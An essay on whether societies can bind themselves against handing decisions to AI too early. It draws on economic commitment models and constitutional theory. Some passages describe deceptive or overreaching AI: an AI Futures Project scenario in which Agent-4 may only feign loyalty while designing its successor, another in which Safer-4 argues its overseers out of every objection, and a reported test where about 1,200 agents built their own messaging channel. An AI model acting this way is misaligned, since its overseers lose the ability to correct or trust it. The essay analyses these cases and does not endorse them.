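# Can societies credibly precommit against over-delegating decisions to AI systems?

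## What it means for a society to bind itself against handing decisions to AI

A commitment device removes a later option in advance, or makes it harder to take, so that people keep to a plan when they are tempted to abandon it. Savers use one when they put money in an account that restricts withdrawals, and governments use one when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. A society might be able to do the same with AI. It may judge now that people should keep making certain decisions until there is more reason to trust AI systems, but expect to hand those decisions over too early because the systems are quick and cheap or because a rival has already delegated its own. The question is whether a rule adopted beforehand could withstand that pressure, and whether adopting one would be wise.

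Delegation means giving a person or thing the authority to decide on your behalf. Patients delegate to surgeons, and legislatures delegate to regulators, and this is not generally considered improper in itself. Over-delegation to AI means giving an AI system authority over a decision before the evidence of its reliability, or people's ability to take the authority back, justifies it. A handover that people can reverse within a week requires less evidence than one they can never reverse.

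### The handover dispute of November 2026

AI companies began to quarrel publicly over this question on 25 November 2026. Citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that a common view inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, favours surrendering some decision-making power to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far beyond human ability. Supporters of this view argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. By the same reasoning, they argue, once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical.

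Mills compared this with past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei had told *The New York Times* in February that where lives and safety are at stake "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and had argued on CBS that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if adversaries deploy them first. He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse, so he does not appear to favor a general handover. Rivals had already spoken against the idea that month. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

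Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender their free will. He repeated Altman's description of handing governance to AI as "a terrible idea", but had a "mixed" view of letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). He accepted that AI that builds the next AI may need limits. He did not address his own earlier remarks (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to 'surrender' to AI*). He also complained that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

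That complaint is partly fair. All of these companies sell systems that take over work and judgement from people, and Castro thought the executives might be closer in practice than their rhetoric suggests. But Amodei's distinction between governing and finishing a task is harder to apply than it looks. Driving a car is plainly a task. Choosing which benefit claims to investigate is a task for the office that does it, but it is also a way of governing the claimants.

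The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) argued in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a democratic process would begin with whether to build advanced AI at all, and that no public has voted for it. On Lovely's reading, Amodei expects oversight by elected governments to take years but the technology to arrive perhaps next year. If Lovely is right, this is a problem for any plan of self-binding, because a society can bind itself only over choices it is actually making.

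Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and formerly advised the White House on AI, tries to describe what people in the field privately expect in *The Silent Consensus* (2026). The piece adapts a lecture he gave at Harvard in October, whose main claim The Harvard Crimson reported in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball told the audience that insiders do not agree that the displacement of humans is good, but "share the intuition that it is inevitable", though he told Mills that some do think it good. This is one insider's impression, and he works for a competitor of Anthropic. Ball rejects the consensus. He argued that anyone who held it five or ten years ago and heard a description of today's systems would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. He also conceded that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat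 human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism "may well have to go out the window".

Someone who thinks the handover is inevitable but bad has a reason to precommit against it, unlike someone who thinks it is good. But expecting the handover to happen anyway is also a reason to doubt that any commitment device will work. Ball seems aware of that doubt, since he opened his team's blog with James Madison's question from the *Federalist* papers, whether it is enough to "trust these parchment barriers against the encroaching spirit of power" (Ball 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*).

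Five days after the Axios story, Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, took the question to a committee of Parliament. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls on nations to rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham warned that AI may soon improve itself with little or no human direction, and he hopes to agree an international compact during Britain's presidency of the G20. Altman could sign up to that principle, and so could Amodei, judging by his post. Agreeing is easy because there is no penalty for breaking such a principle. A commitment is credible when others can expect it to be kept because breaking it is impossible or would lose more than it gains, and nobody in the November dispute had yet offered one like that.

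### Handing over decisions and handing over trust

People who argue about "handover" often mean different things by it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, distinguishes two of these meanings. A decision handoff means letting AI systems make decisions, including when a person formally approves each decision but in practice accepts whatever the system recommends. A trust handoff means putting AI systems in a position where they could do serious harm if they chose to, and relying on them not to.

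A decision handoff can be small or large. A programmer makes a small one by letting an AI choose how to organise a project's files and accepting every suggestion that isn't obviously wrong. The group's scenario includes a large one, in which by July 2028 an American system named Safer-4 is negotiating a treaty with its Chinese counterpart. A human committee has authority over Safer-4 but raises no objection. Whenever the committee objected in the past, Safer-4 explained why the objection was wrong, and the committee was persuaded. This is nominal oversight, meaning human review that formally exists but rarely changes the outcome.

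The programmer makes a small trust handoff by letting a coding model write most of a program, knowing that the model could plant security holes that nobody would notice. The large example, again from the scenario, is Agent-4, a system with thousands of copies running across a company's data centres. It has helped build the security of its own network, and the company now asks it to design and align its successor. If Agent-4 is only pretending to be loyal, its descendants could end up controlling the world.

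Either kind can happen without the other. The AI Futures Project compares the choice to hiring a chief executive. A board may be sure that a candidate will never lie to it or resist dismissal, and still reject them because they would take the organisation in a direction the board does not want. An AI system could likewise be honest and obedient and still be the wrong one to decide. In a hospital, however, the two happen together. Staff who let a system manage patients' treatment because it is more competent than they are also put it in a position to kill those patients.

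One reader of the group's draft found its terms slippery because handoff is a matter of degree, a problem that any rule-maker would also face. A company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, and shareholders spend little time watching them, yet few would say the shareholders had at some point "handed off trust". The same reader doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that felt, at that moment, like handing off trust, and preferred to ask how much oversight remains and how well designed the checks are. Another reader described a case that fits the two categories poorly, in which a president makes every decision personally but relies on briefings written by an AI. The president has kept the decisions but perhaps lost the judgement behind them. The group acknowledged that it would like its concepts to be easier to measure but denied that they were untestable.

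Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. As AI replaces that participation, decision-makers who keep people involved lose ground to those who do not. Pressure in one domain also spreads to others, since firms that profit from automation can use their money to influence the state. On this account, people could lose influence without any coordinated seizure of power. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, draws the same lesson from an incident during security tests, in which some 1,200 OpenAI agents, programs that act with some independence, built themselves a messaging system through steps that were each rational on their own. Fortunato criticises Europe's AI Act for examining individual models, much as regulators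 examined individual banks before the financial crisis.

These are arguments, and the second is an opinion piece built on one episode, but they identify a real difficulty for rules. A rule needs a trigger, and "no handover of society to AI" refers to an event that may never visibly occur. A regulator who approves delegations one at a time could find each of them sensible and miss their combined effect. One response is to write the rule around reserved decisions, which a human must make, such as launching a weapon or sentencing a defendant. An inspector can check whether a judge signed the sentence, but it is much harder to establish whether the judge exercised any judgment.

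### Three ways to bind

The standard example of a commitment device comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, but he knows that once he hears it he will want to steer towards them. He has his crew tie him to the mast, plugs their ears with wax, and tells them to ignore any order to set him free. His problem is time inconsistency, which occurs when a decision-maker no longer prefers today's best plan when the time comes to act. The economist Robert Strotz formalized the problem in the mid-1950s.

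Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and later nuclear deterrence, noticed that binding oneself can also influence other people. A general who burns the bridge behind his army shows the enemy that his troops will not retreat. A government deciding how much to delegate to AI may fear its own impatience, and it may also fear that a rival will delegate first. A restraint that the rival can see and believe might ease the pressure on both of them, while a private resolution would not ease the rival's fears.

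The burned bridge is an example of **removing the option**. A military might build a missile system with no electronic connection between the software that recommends a launch and the mechanism that performs it. While the connection is missing, no official has to resist using it. But engineers can rebuild a bridge, and adding a software connection costs much less.

**Attaching a cost** discourages a choice without ruling it out, as a bank does when it charges for early withdrawal from a savings account. A legislature can fine officials who let an AI system make a reserved decision. It can also entrench a rule, making it harder to change than ordinary law, for example by requiring a supermajority or a delay. Many such rules include an escape clause, which lets the rule be suspended under stated conditions or at a stated cost. A fixed cost deters only if it exceeds the gain from breaking the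 rule, and with AI that gain is likely to grow. A fine that deterred a ministry from using a mediocre system may no longer deter it once the system is excellent, or once a neighbouring country has an excellent one.

The remaining method is **giving the power to someone else**, such as a court, an independent agency, or other governments under a treaty. Ulysses relied on his crew as well as the rope, since they could have untied him, but they had wax in their ears and couldn't hear the song. Judges and regulators are exposed to the same temptation as the rest of society, and they usually answer in the end to the people who want the restriction lifted. The AI Futures Project mentions a way around this, in which the United States and China might let suitably trained AI systems enforce an agreement between them because neither side can trust humans to keep their word. That commitment would itself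 depend on a trust handoff, so it would be only as safe as the systems enforcing it.

### What success would require

A good rule has to stop premature delegation without blocking delegation that has become justified. It is easy to do only one of these. A permanent ban stops premature delegation but also blocks the justified kind, while a rule that any minister can waive blocks neither. The harm from blocking justified delegation is easy to underestimate. If an AI system drives or diagnoses better than people do, keeping humans in control leads to avoidable deaths every year, and preventing those deaths is the core of the moral case for delegating.

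The AI Futures Project predicts that the people in charge of powerful AI will hand over trust too early, while the risks still outweigh the benefits, and hand over decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after that human has stopped doing much except slow things down. AI systems would then be able to seize control while problems they could have solved remained unsolved. The group calls this a "hot take" and says it is not confident, and no data support the prediction. Still, it points to a possible flaw in laws that require a human signature, which are a popular kind of rule. Such a law restricts the handoff of decisions but does not stop a company from letting a model run its own data centre and design its successor. If the prediction is right, the law would also further delay a handoff of decisions that was already going to come too late.

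Even when a rule is well targeted, people may later want to lift it. Ulysses' crew could safely ignore whatever he shouted because the Sirens' song would change his wishes but not the danger from the rocks. A legislature that wants to lift its rule after six years may likewise be tempted, with no better grounds for relying on the AI system than before, or it may have gathered good evidence in that time that gives it new grounds.

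Some changes of mind about delegation are easy to classify. Accident records showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers are a reason to delegate driving, and someone who changes sides on seeing them has learned something. Amodei's remark about autonomous weapons is harder to classify. If an adversary deploys them first, abstaining becomes riskier, but nobody has learned anything new about how reliable one's own weapons are. That looks like the kind of temptation a rule should guard against. Yet the AI Futures Project counts a desperate arms race among the reasons why handing over might be the least bad choice, and whether a delegation is justified surely depends in part on the alternatives. Two well-informed people could agree on every fact here and still disagree about whether the case for delegating had become stronger or only the temptation had.

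It is even harder for outsiders to tell whether officials have given in to pressure or have learned that the system works. Officials will cite speed, savings and better results in both cases, and they may be sincere in both. Much of the evidence will come from the system itself or from companies that want to sell it. An observer of the committee that supervises Safer-4 would see a long run of approvals whether the committee had rightly come to trust the system's advice or had grown tired of losing arguments. The committee's own members might not know which had happened. A legislature can help future observers a little by writing down, when it adopts the rule, what evidence would justify lifting it, so that anyone can later compare the reasons for repeal with the list. The list cannot include evidence that nobody foresaw, and because the technology changes so quickly, that may be much of the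 evidence that matters.

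## Models of why governments break their own rules

A government can break its own rule even when it has learned nothing new and its goals haven't changed. Economists have modelled this since the 1950s. Their basic models leave out new evidence to isolate the effect of temptation. The examples come from household saving and monetary policy, but the pattern also fits AI, because delegating decisions brings immediate benefits and later harm.

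### Plans that their own makers abandon

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who must decide how to spread the consumption of a fixed stock of goods over time. The person weights each date according to how far it is from today. Under the best plan, one more unit would add the same weighted benefit at every date.

Suppose the person later reconsiders the plan, always giving the current year a weight of 1 and every later year a weight of 0.5. In 1956 this person gives 1957 and 1958 equal weight, and so plans to consume the same amount in each. When 1957 arrives, its weight rises to 1 while that of 1958 is still 0.5, so the person now wants to consume more in 1957 than planned, even though nothing unexpected has happened. Strotz showed that people who keep reconsidering will confirm their original plan only if the weights decline at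 a constant rate, as with compound interest.

People who foresee the problem can respond in two ways. They can precommit, as Ulysses did, and as Strotz did when he had his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, giving up interest he could have earned. Or they can give up on the ideal plan and choose the best one they will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. A society that doubts its rules on AI will hold could plan this way by assuming that it will hand over decisions too early and spending money now to make that less harmful, for instance by keeping the staff and records needed to take the decisions back.

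Strotz thought people do not precommit more often because they don't know what they will want later or which opportunities will appear, and so will give something up to keep their options open. That reason applies at least as strongly to a technology that changes as fast as AI.

### Governments that are not impatient

Governments can also break their own rules without being impatient. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a government that weighs the whole future correctly and pursues a goal everyone agrees on, but still ends up with a worse result than it could have had, because people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow.

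The simplest example in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people believed the government would never pay for dams, they would stay away. But they know that once enough houses stand there, the sensible policy will be to protect them. So they build, and the government then puts up the dams. Each decision is reasonable at the time, and only a law against building there would have prevented the outcome.

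The inflation case works in the same way. Unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected:

unemployment = normal rate + λ × (expected inflation − actual inflation)

The positive number λ measures how strongly a surprise affects jobs. In an invented example, λ is 1, the harm from inflation is the square of its rate, and each percentage point of unemployment does 4 units of harm.

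1. If people expect no inflation, the government can create 2 percent. This does 4 units of harm but cuts unemployment by two points, which is worth 8.
2. People understand this and come to expect 2 percent, so they build it into wages and prices. Inflation of 2 percent no longer surprises anyone, and unemployment returns to normal.
3. The government could now go back to zero inflation, but that would raise unemployment by two points. It would do 8 units of harm to avoid 4, so the government leaves inflation at 2 percent.

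Society ends up with inflation and no extra jobs. A government that could not create inflation would have the same unemployment and stable prices. Kydland and Prescott stress that the policymakers in such cases are choosing what is best in the situation they face, and are neither stupid nor evil.

AI could create the same problem as flood plains, where people build houses because they expect the government to protect them later. Suppose a law says that doctors must decide on treatment, but hospitals expect the ministry to grant exemptions once AI systems are good, so they train fewer doctors. When they apply for an exemption, the ministry agrees because refusing would leave patients without care. Requiring hospitals to keep enough trained doctors might prevent this, unlike a rule about who signs the treatment plan, because it applies earlier, while hospitals are still deciding how many doctors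 to train.

Kydland and Prescott wanted policy rules that were simple enough for everyone to notice a deviation, and hard to change "in all but emergency situations". They suggested that Congress could legislate such rules to take effect after two years. With AI, a government that fears a rival's progress can easily call it an emergency and use that exception to change the rules.

A simpler account of inflation reintroduces impatience. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy*, McCallum (2010) writes that looser monetary policy raises output and employment within two or three months, while inflation follows after one or two years. Looser policy is therefore more attractive to policymakers with shorter horizons. McCallum notes that economists of nearly every school accept this difference in timing, though they disagree about its cause.

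### A worked example

The same timing can apply to delegation. Giving an AI system authority over a decision brings an immediate gain, g, such as faster service, and a later loss, L, such as errors that people discover too late to reverse. The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. L is 16.

A planner who decides in advance counts the gain, g, and the later loss of 16 in full, and so wants to delegate only if g is greater than 16. The officials who decide on the day multiply everything that comes later by β, which is 0.5 here. They count the loss as 8 and delegate if g is greater than 8, so they over-delegate when g is between 8 and 16.

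A rule can add a penalty, k, that officials incur immediately if they delegate, such as a fine on their department or the end of their career. They then delegate only if g exceeds βL + k. For this threshold to match the planner's, L, the penalty must equal (1 − β)L, which is 8.

| Immediate gain | Planner (threshold 16) | Officials without a rule (threshold 8) | Officials with k = 8 (threshold 16) | Officials with k = 8 and a rival's pressure of 5 (threshold 11) |
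|---|---|---|---|---|
| g = 10 | Keep | Delegate | Keep | Keep |
| g = 14 | Keep | Delegate | Keep | Delegate |
| g = 18 | Delegate | Delegate | Delegate | Delegate |

With a breach cost of 8, the officials do what the planner wants in all three cases. At g = 18 they delegate and accept the penalty, so the rule works like a price. The form of the penalty affects whether society still gains from the delegation. If a ministry pays a fine to the treasury, the money stays within the government. If the penalty is 8 units of wasted effort, a delegation that should have left society better off by 2 leaves it worse off by 6.

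The last column adds a rival that has already delegated, which puts pressure, r, of 5 on the officials. Their threshold drops from 16 to 11, so they break the rule at g = 14. The rule has failed if the officials are only afraid of looking backward. But if holding back really harms the country by 5, the planner would count that harm too and would also delegate whenever g is above 11. Amodei's argument about autonomous weapons is hard to judge because it also depends on which kind of pressure is involved.

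The rule-makers could respond by raising k to 13, which would restore the threshold of 16 while the rival is present. But if the rival later withdrew, the threshold would be 21 and the officials would turn down a delegation worth 18. Central banks face a similar problem. Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues (2024) argue in *Changing Central Bank Pressures and Inflation* that global economic forces now push inflation upward, and that keeping it low would require an offsetting change, such as stronger central bank independence.

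**Mistakes about the loss.** Suppose the rule-makers set k at 8 because they believe L is 16, but the true loss is 24 and the officials know it. The officials' threshold is then 12 + 8 = 20, but it should be 24. If the true loss is only 8, their threshold is 12 but should be 8, so they refuse a useful delegation at g = 10. In both cases the officials' knowledge corrects half of the mistake. If they share the mistaken belief, none of it is corrected. This is a serious weakness for rules on AI, because people disagree about the size of the eventual loss more than about almost anything else.

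The two-year delay that Kydland and Prescott proposed would also help here. In their model the delay removes the benefit of surprising people, whereas in this example it postpones the gain, so officials multiply both g and L by β. They compare 0.5g with 0.5L and reach the planner's answer without any penalty. Strotz similarly trusted people to make good decisions about their own saving as long as the plan started "a couple of years from now". However, justified delegations must also wait two years, and officials may be able to repeal the delay when they become impatient.

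### When two countries watch each other

The example extends to two countries, each with g = 14 and L = 16, where a country loses 5 if the other delegates and it does not. Without a rule, officials in both countries delegate regardless of what the other country does, since 14 is more than 8.

A breach cost of 8 in both countries changes this. Delegating now leaves officials worse off by 2, because they gain 14 but lose the breach cost of 8 and another 8. If they expect the other country to hold back, they hold back too. If they expect it to delegate, they also delegate, because they would rather lose 2 than 5. It is therefore stable for both countries to hold back or for both to delegate. Each country's rule survives only while its officials expect the other country to keep its own, so a rumour that one will delegate could be enough to make both break their rules.

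This applies only to gains between 11 and 16. At g = 10 each country holds back even if the other delegates, and at g = 18 each delegates regardless of what the other does. So an agreement between rivals would be most useful in the middle of the range, where each has some reason to delegate but would be better off if neither did. The agreement would also have to let each side check that the other is complying.

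*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race to develop powerful AI in which each team chooses how much care to take. Taking less care makes a team more likely to finish first, but the winner's level of care determines the chance of a disaster that harms everyone. More teams and more hostility between them can increase the danger. Knowing one another's capabilities can also increase it, because teams may then take greater risks when the race is close.

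This is consistent with Schelling's point that restraint works better when a rival can see it, because Schelling's general revealed that he could not retreat, while the teams in the race reveal how close they are to winning. A verification agreement might reveal both, since inspectors who confirm that a ministry has not connected an AI system to its decisions may also find out how good the system is.

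The race model assumes a single finish line and a winner who takes everything. It fits a company deciding whether to let an AI system design its successor, because the company would be entrusting the system with a task whose results may be irreversible. It fits a tax office much less well, because the office can delegate one kind of case, check the results and stop.

### How much discretion to leave

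Besides imposing a penalty, a society can choose a different decision-maker. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, showed that a society can benefit from a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the society itself does. The public expects less inflation from such a banker, and so gets less. But when a large shock hits the economy, the banker does too little to protect jobs. Rogoff concluded that the banker should put a large but finite weight on inflation.

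The equivalent for AI would be a regulator who worries more about over-delegation than the public does. In the worked example, a regulator who is as impatient as the officials but counts the loss double would delegate only when g exceeded 16. One who counts the loss four times would delegate only when g exceeded 32, and would refuse many systems that do more good than harm.

Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model lets the government overrule a conservative central banker, but only if it accepts a penalty. In ordinary times overruling isn't worth the penalty, so the banker acts freely. In an extreme crisis it would be, so the banker anticipates this and gives the government what it needs. The government may then never have to use its power, which makes the history of such a rule hard to interpret. If ministers have never overruled a regulator, the reason may be that they respect it or that it gives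 in before they act.

Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, favours escape clauses and argues that central banks made the recession after 2008 longer and deeper by failing to use one quickly. He also thinks it would have been a mistake to fix the growth rate of the money supply in the US constitution, as Milton Friedman wanted, because Friedman did not foresee how new payment systems would destabilise the demand for money. A constitutional rule about what AI may decide could go wrong in the same way if it relied on today's definition of a decision.

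Some economists deny that firmness has to be traded for flexibility, because a rule can tell the central bank how to respond to changing conditions. McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that a central bank can respond to recessions without producing higher average inflation. Rogoff replies that someone still has to adjust the numbers in such rules as the economy changes, which brings back the temptation. For AI, McCallum's approach would mean a rule that permits delegation once a system passes certain tests, and it would work as long as the tests still measured what mattered.

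Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, asked which restriction is best when new information will arrive but only the tempted person will see it. Their main case is a saver who will learn how urgently they need money now. Outsiders can't verify that need, so leaving the saver free to choose lets them act on real information but also lets them give in to temptation. If outsiders could verify it, a contract could set how much the saver may spend in each situation, and there would be no trade-off.

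The best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving. Suppose temptation makes the saver give later consumption half its proper weight, so that someone whose need is 1 asks for as much money as an untempted person whose need is 2. If no real need is greater than 1.5, no untempted person would ask for that much, so nothing is lost by refusing the request. Amador and colleagues identify a condition on the distribution of needs under which the minimum is the only restriction required, leaving the saver free to choose any amount above it. They also show that the minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger.

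The same mathematics applies to governments that want more spending than their citizens do, with a spending cap as the restriction. For AI, the restriction might be a limit on how much authority a system can hold. An agency would be free to let a system settle claims up to a certain sum, but could not let it settle larger ones.

This result depends on there being a largest possible need. In a footnote, Amador and colleagues consider a distribution with no upper limit, for which the best policy is to impose no restriction at all if extreme needs are common enough. This assumption seems to me to divide people in the argument over AI, though they rarely put it this way. Those who expect AI to prevent disasters that no human could prevent think the benefits could be large enough to justify a request for delegation, however extreme it looked. Others think that beyond some point a request for more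 delegation is evidence of temptation. Both groups could accept the same model and still disagree about whether a ceiling is wise.

Independent testing could reduce the conflict. If a body that both sides trust can verify how reliable a system is, the rule can refer to the body's findings, and officials need less discretion. A country with good evaluators could therefore reasonably adopt a stricter rule than one that has to rely on its officials' claims.

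Most of these models treat each shock as independent of the last. But AI capabilities accumulate, so a government that has good reason to delegate more this year will probably have good reason to do so next year. Halac and Yared (2012), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Persistent Shocks*, studied government spending when shocks persist in this way. Under the best rule they found, a high need for spending weakens fiscal discipline afterwards, and a low need restores it. Repeated high needs can push the government to the maximum debt. If AI keeps improving, a similar rule for delegation might loosen year after year and rarely tighten.

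### Who punishes a breach

The models so far take the breach cost as given, but in practice someone has to impose it. McCallum objected in 1995 that contracts between a government and its central bank "merely relocate" the inconsistency, because a government tempted to create inflation is also tempted not to enforce the contract.

In the worked example, officials who want to delegate at g = 14 see a gain of 14 and a loss that looks like 8, so they stand to gain 6 if they can avoid the penalty. If they would lose only 2 by abolishing the regulator, they would abolish it, delegate and come out 4 ahead. The rule's strength is the smaller of the penalty and the loss officials would take by removing it, so a larger fine on paper would make no difference here.

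Referees raised this objection when Rogoff tried to publish his 1985 paper, calling an independent central bank a "superficial veil" that the government could remove whenever it liked. Rogoff replies that independence creates friction, which may be enough. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) explain that political institutions could create this friction by slowing down the rewriting of a contract, reducing what a government gains by it or preventing it altogether. They cite the European Central Bank as an example of credible delegation.

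Making a commitment harder to break can also deter governments from making it. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, observe that a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments is the penalty for going back on them. A legislature that expects to need AI in an emergency may therefore choose a rule that it can easily break.

Another approach assumes no outside enforcer. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Self-Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2017) look for budget rules that a government would rather keep than break, backed by punishments that people would choose to carry out. They find that the best rule in their model is a deficit limit, and that breaching it should bring the harshest such punishment, though even that may not be very severe. If the highest penalty anyone would impose in the worked example were 5, the threshold would stop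 at 13, whatever penalty the statute set.

The best-known historical argument for self-enforcing rules is about English government debt. Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that the Stuart kings had trouble borrowing because nobody could stop them from defaulting. After the revolution of 1688, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and the courts became more independent. Lenders had influence in Parliament, so a default would have hurt people who could resist it. The government then borrowed far more, and the interest rate it paid fell from 14 percent on some loans in the early 1690s to around 3 percent by the late 1730s.

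The political scientist David Stasavage argued that the new institutions did not reassure lenders straight away, because their credibility depended on which party controlled them. The Whigs had close ties to the government's creditors, while many Tories represented landowners, who paid the taxes that serviced the debt. Borrowing became reliably cheap only after 1715, once the Whigs were dominant. If he is right, a parliamentary veto over AI delegation would be only as strong as the controlling party's commitment to limiting delegation.

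Weingast's 1997 article *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* models how citizens can punish a ruler. The ruler faces two groups and needs the support of at least one, so he can take from one group and share the proceeds with the other. The groups could stop this together, but resisting alone fails and leaves a group worse off, so neither resists unless it expects the other to. A constitution can help by stating in advance what counts as a breach, so that both groups react to the same one. This is another reason to write rules around reserved decisions, since judges and defence lawyers would notice at the same time if a court let an AI system pass sentence.

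In *Parchment and Politics* (2011), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson took up Madison's worry that written limits on power would be mere "parchment barriers", asking why powerful people would obey a constitution that stands in their way. Part of his answer is that groups build their plans and careers around an institution, then defend it because changing it would hurt them. A rule that reserves sentencing for judges has the support of judges and of everyone who has learned to work with them.

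The same process can protect a delegation to AI. Once a ministry has dismissed its caseworkers and signed a ten-year contract, the supplier and the managers who chose it have an interest in keeping the system, and the people who would have defended human decisions have found other jobs. So it matters which arrangement is established first, because a rule adopted after the handover would face organised opposition and have few supporters.

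AI adds a difficulty that the lenders of the 1690s did not face. They could punish the Crown because it needed their money. Judges, soldiers and civil servants can punish a government because it needs their work, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes how AI could remove that need. In the worked example, this means the penalty k falls while the gain g rises. If g grows from 10 to 14 as the system improves, and k shrinks from 8 to 5 as the staff who could have gone on strike become easier to replace, the threshold drops to 13. Officials then break a rule that had been safe, even though the loss is still 16 and no rival has appeared.

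## Whether today's voters may bind tomorrow's

If a legislature wrote a rule on AI that later governments could not break, many of the people living under it twenty years later would have been children when it passed. They could fairly ask who gave their parents the right to bind them. Ulysses does not face this objection, because he was tied to the mast on his own orders.

### Elster's change of mind

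In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the most influential modern work on self-binding, the political theorist Jon Elster wrote mainly about how a rational individual copes with a weak will, but he suggested in passing that periodic elections might be "the electorate's method of binding itself". Others had already extended the idea from one person to a whole people. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) collects several examples, including Friedrich Hayek's picture of a constitution as Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk. A US senator in 1871 called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments".

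Elster withdrew the suggestion in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), writing, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He now thought it misleading to treat a society as a very large individual, because constitutions may lack the power to bind anyone, and where they do bind, the people who write them are often restraining others. He credited the second point to the historian Jens Arup Seip, who had told him that in politics people never try to limit themselves, only others.

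Seip's remark is a useful test for any proposed rule on AI. If a medical association campaigns for a law that only doctors may decide on treatment, the law restrains hospitals and patients, and the doctors keep their jobs. The law may still be good, but nobody should defend it as a case of society binding itself.

Rothwell thinks Elster gave up too much by assuming that a real commitment must be self-imposed, when people often have commitments they never chose. This may justify calling a constitution a commitment, but it doesn't explain why the voters of 2046 should accept this particular commitment.

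### Weakness of will or honest disagreement

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron took the objection further, as Kis (2009) explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*. Ulysses thinks clearly before he reaches the Sirens and badly once he hears them, but a legislature twenty years later may be just as clear-headed as the earlier one and simply disagree with it. There is then no reason to treat the earlier majority's view as what society really wants. Waldron accepts that the public sometimes panics, but panics are short, and a mandatory delay can deal with them while leaving the final decision to the majority.

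He also notes that Ulysses gave his crew exact instructions, whereas judges have to interpret abstract principles. A court applying Burnham's principle that humans must always retain control over AI would have to decide what counts as control, and would thereby make policy.

The suggestion about delay is less convincing for AI than for panics. Commercial and military pressure to delegate could keep growing for decades, so a government might still want to give in when the waiting period ended. Waldron's main point still holds, though, because a majority that has watched an AI system perform well for ten years doesn't have impaired judgment like a drunk person's.

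Stephen Holmes tried to show that the conflict between democracy and constitutional limits is partly an illusion. In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), he asks why a framework ratified two centuries ago should have such power over people's lives today. His answer, as Kis reports it, is that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide, and they cannot reopen that question at every vote. A generation that fixes the procedure and makes it hard to change therefore enables later generations to act.

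Waldron replies that choosing a procedure isn't really precommitment, because it leaves every outcome open. Kis answers that some procedures are more likely than others to produce good decisions, so even people with no weakness of will have a reason to bind themselves to a better one. Kis adds that Waldron's objections would also apply to elected assemblies, which Waldron supports, because representatives are a tiny minority who use their own judgement and may disagree with most citizens.

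Reserved decisions fall between these positions. A law that only a judge may pass sentence looks like a procedure because it leaves every sentence open, but it also denies later voters an option they might want, letting a machine do the sentencing. Kis's argument supports the law only while judges are more likely than AI systems to sentence well. Holmes's argument would support some rules even after that changed, such as a rule against giving an AI system final authority over legislation, because later voters would lose the means of disagreeing with the people who gave it that authority. The argument would not extend to a rule against letting AI read X-rays, since voters would keep those means either way.

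A vote wouldn't remove that difficulty. Waldron also objects that adopting a constitutional right democratically does not make the right itself democratic, since a people could vote for undemocratic policies. González-Ricoy (2013) tries to answer this objection in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*. If Waldron is right, the objection applies equally to a referendum that hands government to an AI system.

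### The rule against binding successors

Lawyers reached a similar view long before Waldron. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that each parliament has equal and absolute authority, so an earlier one cannot bind a later one. A. V. Dicey wrote in 1885 that there is "no law that Parliament cannot change". American courts have taken the same view of ordinary statutes. After Ohio "permanently established" a county seat at Canfield, the Supreme Court held in 1879 that a later legislature could move the seat.

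Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes a further argument, based on the US Constitution, from the law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport. They argue that a statute that stopped later legislatures from acting would work like a constitutional provision, but the Constitution can be amended only by its own, much harder procedure.

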